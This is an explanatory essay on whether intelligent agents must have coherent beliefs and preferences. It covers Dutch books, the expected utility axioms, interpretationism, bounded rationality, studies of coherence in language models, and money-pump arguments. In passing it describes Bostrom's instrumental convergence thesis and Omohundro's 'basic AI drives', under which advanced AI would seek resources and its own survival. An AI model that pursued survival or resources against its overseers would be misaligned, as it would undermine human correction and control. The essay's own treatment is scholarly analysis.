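# Must intelligent agents be rationally coherent?

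## What coherence, intelligence and rationality mean here

In philosophy and decision theory, an agent is coherent when its beliefs and its preferences each follow certain rules of consistency. The usual rules for beliefs are the laws of probability, and those for preferences are the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard account of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. Writers on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often assume that a sufficiently intelligent agent would satisfy both sets of rules, regardless of its hardware or goals. Other researchers think this assumption is false, or true only in some weak sense, and a fair amount of the disagreement depends on what "coherence", "intelligence" and "rationality" mean.

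The assumption that any intelligent agent must choose as if it were maximising some quantity is attractive because it would let people predict something about minds that do not yet exist, using tools economists have already built for such agents. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, notes that economists and game theorists commonly assume expected utility maximisers, and then asks why anyone should expect agents to behave like that. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, have a more practical reason for asking. They argue that to trust an agent, people need its values to be coherent as well as reasonable. If an agent's choice in one situation is no guide to its choice in a related one, its good behaviour in tested situations is weak evidence of how it will behave in others.

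### Three readings of "must"

"Must" could express a constitutive claim, that coherence is part of what an intelligent agent is, so nothing could be one without it. On this reading, a system whose attitudes clashed badly enough would not believe or want anything in any good sense, so it would not be an intelligent agent. Kiesewetter and Worsnip describe a moderate version in *Structural Rationality*. Suppose someone believes that she must get on her bike now if she is to go shopping today, is fully aware that she does not intend to get on it, and has no disposition to change either attitude. Arguably she does not intend to go shopping, whatever she says. This version requires only a disposition to revise clashing attitudes once the agent is fully aware of them, so an agent can still be very incoherent in ways she has not noticed.

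On a causal reading, intelligent agents can be incoherent, but training, competition or their own efforts at self-correction tend to remove the incoherence. Levine's example is an agent with circular preferences that pays to trade around the circle and ends up poorer than it began. Over time, competition may favour agents that look like maximisers, even if nobody designed them that way. The strength of this tendency matters at least as much as its existence. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021) finds "non-zero pressure" toward coherence in systems that already have some goal-directedness, but denies that advanced systems must be coherent. Computation also limits how coherent an agent can be. To meet the classical standard in full, an agent would have to update exactly on all its evidence and search an exponentially large space of possible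 futures, which Levine considers a serious drawback of the whole picture.

The claim can also be read statistically, to mean that more capable systems tend to be more coherent. This reading allows exceptions and doesn't assume any particular mechanism. Researchers can test it directly, and so far they disagree. Ajayi and colleagues dispute an earlier claim by Mazeika and colleagues that coherent preferences emerge in language models as the models grow. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) examines the opposite hypothesis, that behaviour becomes less coherent as intelligence rises.

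A single machine that was highly intelligent but badly incoherent would not refute the statistical claim, because a tendency can have exceptions. It would refute the causal claim only if the claim's defender had said that pressure toward coherence always produces it. A defender of the constitutive claim would question whether the machine really had the beliefs and goals attributed to it, which no simple experiment can settle.

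### Coherence of belief

Formal treatments start from credences, which are degrees of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the laws of probability, a certainty has credence 1, and when two things cannot both happen, the credence that one or the other happens is the sum of the credences in each. It is certain that tomorrow it will either rain or not, so an agent's credences in rain and in no rain must add up to 1.

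Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. If its credences set the prices at which bets look fair, as is usually assumed, it will pay 0.60 for a ticket worth 1.00 if it rains and another 0.60 for a ticket worth 1.00 if it stays dry. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the agent spends 1.20, collects 1.00 and loses 0.20 whatever the weather. Philosophers call this a Dutch book, meaning a set of bets that are each fair by the agent's credences but together lose money whatever happens. An agent whose credences add up to less than 1 can also be made to lose. With credences of 0.4 and 0.4, it would sell both tickets for a total of 0.80 and then owe 1.00, which is why the philosopher Alan Hájek includes bets "bought or sold" in his definition. Even a small error can guarantee a loss. In the example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, an agent with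 credences of 0.51 and 0.51 is sure to lose two cents.

Philosophers accept the arithmetic but disagree about what it shows. An agent can decline to bet, and Kiesewetter and Worsnip report a common objection that a purely hypothetical loss, which only someone with full knowledge of the agent's mind could inflict, seems the wrong sort of thing to make anybody irrational. On that view, the bets reveal a fault the agent already had. Other philosophers have extended the argument, and the encyclopedia's main entry on Dutch book arguments includes versions about how credences should change over time as well as how they should fit together at one moment.

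Coherence in this sense is a property of combinations of beliefs or credences. Kiesewetter and Worsnip describe a case in which the evidence permits a credence of 0.61 in a claim and would equally permit 0.4 in its denial. Neither credence is unreasonable alone, but an agent that holds both is incoherent, because they add up to 1.01 instead of 1. Plain beliefs can be inconsistent even when the person holding them seems sensible. For example, an author may believe every claim in her book but write in the preface that the book doubtless contains errors. Credences avoid this inconsistency. If she is 99% sure of each of 300 independent claims, she should be only about 5% sure that all of them are true.

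### Coherence of choice

The rules for choice apply to preferences among options, including gambles with known probabilities, which decision theorists call lotteries. In 1944, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the best-known version, which has four axioms.

Completeness means that, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. A diner satisfies it if, for any two dishes on the menu, she either wants one more or would happily let the waiter pick. Completeness is less plausible when the options are very different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) questions whether an agent should be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. Completeness holds automatically if a preference is just whatever the agent would pick, since a forced choice always produces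 a pick. But if a preference is a judgment that one option is better, an agent can lack one. Experiments that force a language model to choose between two statements, as Ajayi and colleagues' do, therefore cannot easily distinguish a missing judgment from indifference.

Transitivity requires, for example, that a diner who ranks fish at least as high as stew, and stew at least as high as an omelette, also ranks fish at least as high as the omelette. People can violate this requirement when they focus on different features in different comparisons. In the encyclopedia's example, a car buyer thinks about speed when comparing the first car with the second, safety when comparing the second with the third, and looks when comparing the first with the third. She may therefore prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Those preferences would expose her to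 a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to her but together leave her with a sure loss.

Continuity requires that, given a good option, a middling one and a bad one, some gamble between the good and the bad is exactly as desirable to the agent as the middling one. Many people reject this when the bad option is death, and insist that no chance of dying is small enough to accept for $10. The same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, even though crossing carries a small chance of being killed.

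Independence says that a preference between two gambles should not depend on a part they share. A diner who prefers fish to stew should also prefer a coin toss between fish and salad to a coin toss between stew and salad, because if the coin lands on salad she gets the same meal either way. This is hard to deny in the abstract, but in 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described choices in which many people violate it without seeming foolish. In the encyclopedia's version, a draw from 100 tickets decides the prize. One option pays $2,400 on every ticket. The other pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on the next 33 tickets and $2,400 on the last 66. Many people take the certain $2,400. If both options instead pay nothing on the last 66 tickets, many people choose the one that could pay $2,500, although only the shared part has changed. No assignment of utilities to the sums of money gives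 both choices the highest expected utility.

### Expected utility and representation theorems

The expected utility of an act is the value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability and added up. For an act A with possible outcomes o:

EU(A) = Σ P(o | A) × U(o)

Here P(o | A) is the probability of outcome o if the agent does A, and U(o) is the outcome's utility, a number for how much the agent values it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* applies the formula to a walker who thinks the chance of rain is 0.6 and is deciding whether to take an umbrella. She assigns a utility of 5 to staying dry while carrying the umbrella, 0 to getting wet, and 10 to staying dry without carrying it. Taking the umbrella gives 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it.

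If the three utilities are 4, 2 and 8 instead, the outcomes are ranked as before, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, compared with 4 for taking it. Utilities therefore have to represent how strongly the agent prefers one thing to another, which we can measure using its preferences over gambles. Suppose someone choosing a holiday prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75.

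A representation theorem shows that any agent whose preferences obey certain axioms acts as if it maximised expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences among lotteries satisfy their four axioms exactly when there is a utility function for which the agent ranks one lottery at least as high as another if and only if its expected utility is at least as great. The preferences determine that function except for its zero point and unit. Their theorem takes the probabilities as given. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage derived both a utility function and a unique probability function from a longer list of axioms about preferences among acts, so an agent who meets his axioms acts as if it had coherent credences as well as coherent preferences.

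These results apply only if an agent satisfies the axioms. They do not show that a given agent, however intelligent, does satisfy them, or that it would be making a mistake if it broke one. Both claims need separate arguments. The results also do not show what happens inside the agent, which may fit the description without ever having computed an expected utility. Critics add, as the encyclopedia reports, that one could equally describe the same agent, making the same choices, as having credences that violate the probability laws and as failing to maximise expected utility. The theorems also leave the content of the utility function open, so an agent may value its own comfort most, or its child's life.

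### Epistemic and instrumental rationality

Rationality is broader than coherence. Cognitive scientists usually divide it into two kinds, as Big Questions Online's *How Can Science Help Us Make Better Choices?* explains. Epistemic rationality is forming beliefs in line with evidence and logic. Instrumental rationality is choosing effective means to one's goals, whatever they are.

An agent can be epistemically rational without being instrumentally rational, and vice versa. The would-be shopper might intend to shop today and have excellent evidence for everything she believes, including that she must get on her bike now. If she stays on the sofa, she is instrumentally irrational even though her beliefs are well supported. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes someone who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of her holds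 gin, when it holds petrol. If we add that she has ignored the label and the smell, her belief is epistemically irrational, but mixing the petrol with tonic is still what someone with her aim and belief should do.

Coherence does not guarantee that an agent responds well to its evidence. Kiesewetter and Worsnip distinguish structural rationality, which is about attitudes fitting together, from substantive rationality, which is about responding to reasons. A believer in astrology may have entirely consistent beliefs. Her credences can obey every law of probability, and no bookmaker can make a Dutch book against her, but she is still wrong about the planets. Coherence does not guarantee good goals either. The encyclopedia gives the example of a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows that pressing a certain button is necessary and sufficient for it. His attitudes are coherent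 when he decides to press the button.

### What counts as intelligence

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean "something like instrumental rationality", or skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He chose this narrow sense because he wanted to work out what powerful systems would do, whether or not they would also count as reasonable. He uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a twinge on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but points out that the man could still be a superb planner, and to that extent very intelligent.

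Psychologists and AI researchers often mean something else by intelligence. Many conceptions of intelligence include good decision making, according to the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*, but standard IQ tests do not measure it. In AI, intelligence usually means broad skill at tasks. Levine cites one measure, the longest task, in the time a skilled human would need, that a system can complete about half the time. For software tasks, it had reached about sixteen hours by May 2026. Using this measure requires no assumption about whether the system has goals or beliefs, let alone coherent ones.

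How we define intelligence partly determines whether intelligent agents must be coherent. If intelligence is instrumental rationality, an intelligent agent's choices must be somewhat coherent almost by definition, and the remaining question is how coherent. If intelligence is skill across many tasks, a system could be highly intelligent and still contradict itself, so people would have to study actual systems to find out how coherent they are. Bostrom's usage is looser than it first appears, since he allows that an agent could be superintelligent without full instrumental rationality in every domain.

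He also formulated two theses that come up often in this debate. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means, such as resources and survival.

Some philosophers hold that an agent could not have beliefs and goals at all without a good deal of coherence. Writers on AI more commonly hold that the wish to avoid losses pushes agents toward coherence. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, sets out the strong form of that argument in order to reject it. According to the first premise, theorems show that any agent who cannot be described as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies, which are worse by the agent's own standards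 than others it could have pursued. The second premise is that sufficiently advanced agents will not pursue such strategies, and the conclusion is that they will be coherent. Thornley replies that no theorem supports the first premise. Others grant that inconsistency can be harmful but value consistency only for its benefits, so they think a sensible agent with limited time would leave some of its inconsistencies unresolved.

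The hot mess view is that more intelligent systems are less coherent, but its proponents use "coherent" in a different sense. *The Hot Mess of AI* measures error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variation between attempts rather than from a consistent mistake. A model that made Allais's pair of choices on every run would violate the independence axiom, but its choices would not vary, so it would not be incoherent by this measure.

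## The view that having beliefs and goals already requires coherence

The best-known argument that coherence is part of being an agent comes from the American philosopher Donald Davidson. In two essays from the 1980s, "Paradoxes of Irrationality" and "Incoherence and Irrationality", both collected in *Problems of Rationality* (2004), he argues that we can attribute beliefs and desires to a creature only if most of its attitudes fit together.

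He starts from how we tell one belief from another. We cannot sensibly say that someone thinks a piece of ice is melting unless she also has many true beliefs about ice, such as that it is cold, solid and related to water. A belief that it is about to rain would hardly be that belief if it didn't tend to make someone who wanted to stay dry pick up an umbrella. Connections like these make the belief what it is, so a creature cannot lose most of them and keep the belief.

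An interpreter who knows nothing about a stranger has to work out her beliefs, her desires and the meaning of her words all at once. Davidson thinks the only way to begin is to assume that she is much like the interpreter, and to allow for differences as evidence of them builds up. Philosophers call this the principle of charity. He also uses it to argue that nobody can choose whether to accept the basic standards of consistency, because a creature that can choose anything already has them.

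Davidson accepts that people are often irrational. He borrows from Freud the case of a man who throws a branch off a park path into a hedge, worries on the way home that it may stick out, and gets off his tram to put it back. Davidson adds that the man himself thinks the trip is not worth the trouble. We can still understand him, because he has a reason for going back and we can see which of his own principles he is ignoring. To explain such cases, Davidson divides the mind into overlapping parts, each more consistent than the whole. A person can then believe something and also believe its negation, provided he never combines the two beliefs. But Davidson holds that nobody can believe an obvious contradiction while seeing that it is one.

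### Dennett's chess computer

The philosopher Daniel Dennett reached a similar view by thinking about prediction. To predict a chess computer's next move, someone could trace the currents in its circuits or study its program, but it is usually much easier to work out which moves are good and assume that the computer will make one of them. Dennett called this method the intentional stance, and held that a system has beliefs and desires if the method reliably predicts the system's behavior. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) classes both philosophers as interpretationists, who hold that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways that others can suitably interpret as rational given them.

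The chess case requires less coherence than it first seems to. A computer that looks only six moves ahead may fall into a trap that closes on the seventh, even though the rules and its goal of winning imply that it should avoid the trap. Someone predicting its moves would therefore do better to assume decent play with limited foresight than perfect play. The method also shows nothing about how the computer would choose outside chess, where it makes no choices.

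### The argument in steps

Taken together, the two philosophers' reasoning comes to something like this:

1. An attitude is the belief or desire it is partly because of its connections with other attitudes, with perception and with action. This supports only a tendency to draw some obvious conclusions and act on them.
2. These connections involve many other attitudes, so no creature can have just one belief. A fair number of the connections must therefore hold, but any particular one could fail.
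3. An interpreter can identify the attitudes only by assuming that the creature is mostly consistent and mostly right. This supports a general background of coherence. Davidson's own phrases are "largely" and "most of the time", and he gives no figure.
4. There is nothing more to having beliefs and goals than being open to this kind of interpretation. This adds no further coherence, but it turns a claim about interpreters into a claim about agents.
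5. The standards that every agent mostly meets include the principles of decision theory. This would support the axioms of expected utility, at least as standards that an agent can fall short of.

People who think beliefs are states inside the head, which could exist even if no interpreter could ever identify them, will reject step 4. But even if the first four steps are right, they give no reason to think that an agent will maximise expected utility. That conclusion needs step 5, for which Davidson gives little support.

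Davidson's main example is a person choosing between a large house at $1,000 a month, a medium one at $800 and a small one at $600. She prefers the large house to the medium one and the medium one to the small one, because each time the extra cost is modest. But she prefers the small house to the large one, because $400 is a lot to save. Davidson objects that whichever house she takes, she will prefer another. She replies that she would take the large one if all three were available, and that she prefers the small one to it only when the medium one is unavailable. He considers arguing that she is open to a Dutch book, but admits that this needs "plenty of questionable assumptions". He concludes that he should never have tried to make her accept decision theory, since everyone already subscribes to it, including people who sometimes violate it.

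This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument, because the renter is easy to understand. She wants space and wants to save money, and we can see why she ranks each pair as she does. If being intelligible is the test of having preferences, she passes despite her circular preferences. Davidson himself says that there is no definite list of basic principles, and that different backgrounds can make "various forms of battiness comprehensible". He also withdraws the word "subscribe" as misleading.

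### Attitudes that are hard to keep once the agent sees them together

Alex Worsnip's *Fitting Things Together* (2021) develops the moderate version of the constitutive claim, illustrated by the shopper who will not get on her bike. This version applies to particular combinations of attitudes, not to the mind as a whole. Worsnip counts a combination as incoherent if the attitudes, by their nature, would dispose anyone fully aware of holding them all to give one up.

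Such a disposition may not always show, for instance because the agent is tired. It is also unclear which combinations the test picks out. Reviewing *Fitting Things Together* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Way finds it hard to make sense of someone who believes p and believes that if p then q, but has no disposition to believe q even with both beliefs in mind. The test therefore seems to make it incoherent to hold the two beliefs without believing q, even for people who have never thought about them together. But Worsnip denies elsewhere in the book that rationality requires us to draw every such conclusion, and many philosophers agree because doing so would clutter the mind with trivial beliefs.

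The test supports the axioms of choice even less. Someone may look carefully at Allais's two pairs of gambles, see that her choices violate independence, and stand by both choices. Her attitudes survive full awareness, so the test gives no reason to call them incoherent. The renter also sees that her preferences form a circle and keeps them, though one could argue that she has really replaced them with preferences that depend on which houses are available.

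### How many of the right inferences an agent must make

Every known agent has limited information, time and memory, which the philosopher Christopher Cherniak called the "finitary predicament" (*Resource Bounded Agents*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In *Minimal Rationality*, Cherniak (1981) argues that to count as an agent at all, a creature must make some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences that look useful to it, and must sometimes remove an inconsistency when one arises. In a companion paper, *Feasible Inferences*, he adds that an agent must be able to make some inferences, but there is no particular inference that every agent must be able to make. Hoek, in *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions*, writes in summary that minimally rational agents see the direct consequences of their beliefs and avoid blatant inconsistencies, but not all inconsistencies.

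Cherniak thought that no physical agent could be fully consistent, and he gave a calculation to support this in a 1986 book with the same title as the 1981 paper. The simplest way to check whether a set of beliefs is consistent is to write out a truth table, which lists every combination of true and false for the basic statements that make up the beliefs. The beliefs are consistent if they are all true on at least one line. Each added statement doubles the number of lines, so n statements need 2ⁿ lines. Cherniak imagined a computer that checks each line in the time light takes to cross a proton and runs for twenty billion years, then an estimate of the age of the universe. He said it could not finish checking 138 logically independent propositions.

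The arithmetic is right. With 138 statements, the table has 2¹³⁸ lines, or about 3.5 × 10⁴¹. A proton is roughly 1.7 × 10⁻¹⵵ metres across, so light crosses it in about 5.6 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds. A machine that checks one line in that time would check about 1.1 × 10⁴¹ lines in twenty billion years (about 6.3 × 10¹⁷ seconds), which is about a third of the table. On these values, it could not finish the table for 137 statements, or for 136 if we use the current estimate of 13.8 billion years. The exact values make little difference, because each new statement doubles the table. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more statements.

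However, a truth table is a very slow way to check consistency. The task is a case of the satisfiability problem, which has practical uses such as scheduling conference sessions, an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*. Modern programs often solve cases with many thousands of statements by ruling out large blocks of the table at once, though most computer scientists expect that no method will be fast in every case. Cherniak's figure is therefore a good argument against requiring complete consistency, but only a weak one against expecting a capable agent to be consistent about most of what matters to it.

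Checking credences for coherence is at least as hard as checking plain beliefs for consistency. An agent that gives credence 1 to every statement in a set is coherent only if the set is consistent, so a general method for checking credences would also have to solve the satisfiability problem. This is one reason logical induction, a later theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical claims, requires full coherence only in the limit.

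The limits of memory add a difficulty separate from computing speed, and Cherniak (1983) criticises philosophers for idealising them away. People can attend to only a few of their beliefs at a time, so two beliefs may conflict for years without the person noticing. Cherniak describes a man who lights a match to see whether a petrol tank is empty. The man knows that flames ignite petrol and does not want to die, but he does not connect the two thoughts in time.

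### Stich's reply that we understand inconsistent people

The philosopher Stephen Stich objected that we make sense of inconsistent people all the time. One of his examples is a boy selling lemonade at 12 cents a glass, who takes a quarter and hands back 11 cents. We have no trouble saying that the boy wants to give the right change and thinks he has, but got the sum wrong.

Dennett replied that it is unclear what the boy believes. He may believe that 25 minus 12 is 11, that a quarter is worth 23 cents, or that the coins in his hand add up to 13. Possibly he believes none of these, and the explanation lies in how his brain does subtraction. This seems a fair point about the mistake, but the boy still has most of his attitudes, such as the beliefs that lemonade costs 12 cents and that he owes his customer some change.

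Stich proposed that we attribute beliefs to people to the extent that they resemble us, including in the mistakes they make. If he is right, our own psychology, not logic, limits whom we can understand. We could easily interpret people who reason badly in familiar ways, but we might struggle to interpret a consistent machine that reasoned very differently from us. Davidson is open to this objection, since he advises the interpreter to begin by assuming that the other person is much like herself. But Stich's cases do not show that a creature could be inconsistent about everything and still have beliefs. We can spot the boy's mistake only because we assume that he understands prices and coins.

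### Interpretationism about language models

Interpretationists can ask whether a language model has beliefs without first settling what happens inside it. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) point out in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that the view does not require consciousness or any particular internal structure. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply it to chatbots in a 2025 paper. They hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions "sufficiently well".

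In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) turned this idea into an experiment on nine models. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, working out who is the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked 16 questions, some about how likely something was and others about what to do. They tested whether one hidden number per case, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief, could account for all its answers. For the most capable models it largely could. When they used a model's probability judgments to predict its decisions, or the reverse, they ranked the outcomes correctly roughly 80% to 95% of the time. Less capable models were much less predictable, and they changed their decisions when the researchers presented an equivalent problem in different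 words, for instance as a bet.

The result fits the first three steps of the argument well. Smolin and Wilder think it can be useful to attribute degrees of belief even to the less capable models, because those models' answers still tend to rise and fall together. They note that people too are sensitive to wording and violate the probability laws. But each case involved a single yes-or-no question about the world, and the main experiment did not test whether a model's credences in different claims obey the probability laws or whether its preferences are circular.

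Whether a model is coherent also depends on what we count as one agent. In a further test on two models, Smolin and Wilder generated several pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each. About half of the variation in the answers came from which piece of reasoning the model was given. Goldstein, commenting on pauldfr's Substack, says that on the view he and Lederman defend, each conversation is its own agent with its own beliefs and desires. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) similarly attributes mental states to the character that emerges in a conversation. If they are right, a model that gives opposite answers in two conversations is more like two people who disagree than one person who is incoherent. Each agent can then more easily count as coherent, but its coherence is less useful for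 predicting what the model will do in the next conversation.

### Coherence by definition

A different way to make coherence necessary is to build it into the definition of intelligence. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter reviewed many definitions and concluded that intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", a summary that Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens (2025), in *Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction*, quote. Legg and Hutter also gave a formula for the intelligence of an agent π:

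Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simpler environments count for more.

Hutter had already described an agent, AIXI, that gets the highest possible score. It treats every such environment as a hypothesis, gives more weight to simpler ones, discards those that conflict with what it has observed, and takes the action with the highest expected reward across the rest. AIXI is defined to maximise expected utility, with reward as the utility. No computer could run it, because no general method can compute K or work through all the hypotheses.

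Even if the ideal agent is coherent, an agent with a high score may not be. Suppose there are 100 equally weighted environments. One agent earns 0.99 in 99 of them and nothing in the last, where it keeps paying to trade around a circle. Its average is about 0.98. A second agent has perfectly coherent credences and preferences, but it earns 0.6 in each environment because it starts with poor guesses about how they work. The first agent is far more intelligent by this measure, although only the second is coherent.

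With Legg and Hutter's weights, such lapses can lower the score even less. An environment whose shortest program is 30 bits long has a weight of 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion, so an agent that behaved absurdly only there would lose at most a billionth of a point. A very high score rules out inconsistencies that lose a lot of reward in simple environments, but not those that lose little reward or rarely matter. The measure is also based on goals set by the environment, so a perfectly coherent agent that cared about something other than the reward could score very badly. Under Bostrom's definition, caring about something else would not make the agent less intelligent, because intelligence is skill in pursuing whatever goals the agent has.

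### The minimum that survives

Cherniak's condition is probably about as much as the constitutive argument can support. To have beliefs and goals, an agent must draw some of the obvious conclusions from what it believes, avoid contradictions it can plainly see, and often do what it thinks will get it what it wants. Nobody has given a convincing account of how much of this is enough, and the answer may well be vague.

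None of the four axioms of expected utility follows from this. The renter violates transitivity, and Allais's gamblers violate independence. Other people violate completeness by leaving very different goods unranked, or continuity by refusing to take any risk of death, however slight, for a small sum. All of them have beliefs and goals that we can readily identify. The probability laws do not follow in full either, because an agent whose credences in rain and in no rain add up to slightly more than 1 still has beliefs about the weather.

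## The view that avoiding losses pushes agents toward coherence

The renter with circular preferences has goals, but a money pump could make her lose some of what she wants. Many people who expect advanced AI to be coherent base that expectation on losses of this kind. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) describes the general form of the argument, in which certain attitudes are criticized because they lead to bad choices. The AI researchers Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky turned it into a prediction. If incoherence makes an agent lose things it wants, whatever makes the agent capable should also tend to make it coherent.

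### A money pump, swap by swap

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay one cent each time to get the item it prefers. It starts with C and 100 cents. A trader offers it B in exchange for C and a cent, and it accepts. The trader then offers A for B and a cent, and after that C for A and a cent. The agent now has C again, and 97 cents. If the trader goes around three times, the agent's holdings change like this:

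| Round | After first swap | After second swap | After third swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, 99 cents | A, 98 cents | C, 97 cents |
| 2 | B, 96 cents | A, 95 cents | C, 94 cents |
| 3 | B, 93 cents | A, 92 cents | C, 91 cents |

Nine swaps have cost the agent nine cents and changed nothing else. It would have done better to refuse them all, so its strategy is dominated. In Yudkowsky's version, from *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), a diner pays a penny to swap mushroom pizza for pineapple, then swaps pineapple for onion and onion for mushroom for free. This version assumes less, because only one of the three preferences has to be strong enough to pay for. The diner could also lose a minute of time instead of a penny.

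The money pump does not show which of the three preferences is the mistake. Three items can be strictly ranked in six ways, and any of these rankings would protect the agent. The pump also works only if the agent's preferences form a full circle and the agent judges each offer on its own, never learning from the last round. Agents whose preferences merely have gaps require a different and more controversial pump.

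### Losses without an adversary

Staying away from cunning traders would not be enough to protect an agent from such losses, as Yudkowsky's hospital example shows. Robert, an administrator, cares only about how many lives he saves. A liver transplant would save one child for $1,000,000, and a dialysis machine would save three people for $100,000. Suppose Robert could spend his last $1,000,000 on either the transplant or ten such machines. If he chooses the transplant, he saves one person instead of thirty, paying $1,000,000 for one life after refusing to pay about $33,000 each for others. Nobody has tricked him, and he may never find out what he gave up.

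If Robert saves as many people as his budget allows, he acts roughly as if he had put a single price on a life, even if he has no price in mind. If he accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and rejects every option above $600,000, with none in between, then prices of $510,000 and $590,000 fit his choices equally well. Large options that can't be split complicate this. With $4 million left, Robert cannot afford a programme that saves 15 people for $5 million, so he may sensibly save 8 people for $4 million, even though each life costs more that way. Someone who didn't know his budget might wrongly call him inconsistent.

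The same reasoning works for agents who care about several things. Yudkowsky's Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades all 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, 3 apples fewer than she started with, because she bought oranges at four apples each and sold them for less. To see that she did badly, we only need to know that she would rather have more apples than fewer, not how much she likes oranges.

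Yudkowsky also tries to show that people with the preferences in Allais's paradox lose. In his version, people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires U($1m) > 0.9 × U($5m). The second requires 0.5 × U($1m) < 0.45 × U($5m), and doubling both sides gives U($1m) < 0.9 × U($5m), so no utilities satisfy both.

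To turn this into a loss, he imagines a switch that selects either the $1 million or the gamble on $5 million. It starts on the $1 million. The player gets nothing if a coin lands heads and whatever the switch selects if it lands tails. Before the toss, she has a 50% chance of $1 million, and she pays a penny to change it to a 45% chance of $5 million. If the coin lands tails, she could now have $1 million for certain, so she pays another penny to move the switch back. Whichever way the coin lands, she would have done better to leave the switch alone.

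She could reply that she values the feeling of certainty. Yudkowsky accepts that people may value this, and that it does not fit into expected utility theory. But he thinks it is unwise to let a minute's comfort decide a choice about millions of dollars. He may be right, but that is advice about what to value. If the comfort is worth two cents to her, it is much less clear that she is losing by her own standards.

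### Omohundro's self-improving systems

An agent that can lose in these ways may keep losing. Omohundro (2007), in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, offered a reason to think advanced AI would not, arguing that self-improvement leads systems toward the kind of agent described in von Neumann's work on economics. *The basic AI drives* (2008) adds that such systems will come to represent their goals as utility functions, and predicts several drives they will share.

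*AGI-08 Talk* (2009) defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal. The talk argues that improving its own software is an unusually good action for such a system, because the benefits last for the rest of its existence. But an accidental change to its goals would also last, so the system will study itself closely and work out exactly what it wants before changing anything. In doing so, it will find preferences that waste resources, such as circular ones.

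He thinks economic competition and evolution also remove irrational behaviour, but only where competitors are already exploiting it. A system that examines its own design can look for "all possible vulnerabilities", including ones nobody has found yet. This is probably the most important part of his argument, because it gives a reason to expect machines to become more coherent than people, who cannot rewrite themselves.

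Omohundro adds that the system will do this only if it is not too expensive, which may be a large exception. Suppose an agent has preferences among 1,000 options. To be sure that none of these preferences are circular, it would have to check almost 500,000 pairs. If each pair costs a hundredth of a cent in computing time, the search costs about $50. An agent that loses 30 cents a year to circular trades would need more than 160 years to recover that, so by its own standards it should probably not bother searching.

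He also overstates the mathematics when he says the expected utility theorem shows that any agent must act as if it maximised expected utility or be open to exploitation. The representation theorems contain nothing about exploitation.

### Agents without visible mistakes

The argument in Yudkowsky's companion essay on the website Arbital, *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, applies whether or not the agent wants to be rational. Suppose an agent pays $50 for a taxi from Berkeley to San Francisco, $50 for another to San Jose and $50 for a third back to Berkeley. The agent may notice that it has wasted $150. If it doesn't, its programmers may notice, or a training process that rewards results may make the behaviour less common. Each can remove a particular loss without aiming at coherence, and if enough of them do so for long enough, few obvious losses should remain.

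He does not expect even a very advanced agent to be fully coherent, because that would take too much computation. Suppose someone asks the agent how likely a mathematical claim is to be true, and it answers 50%. She then asks how likely it is that both the claim and a related lemma are true. While considering the lemma, the agent sees how to prove the claim, so it answers 70%. The answers are inconsistent, because the claim and the lemma cannot be more likely to both be true than the claim is on its own. But the agent never held both opinions at once.

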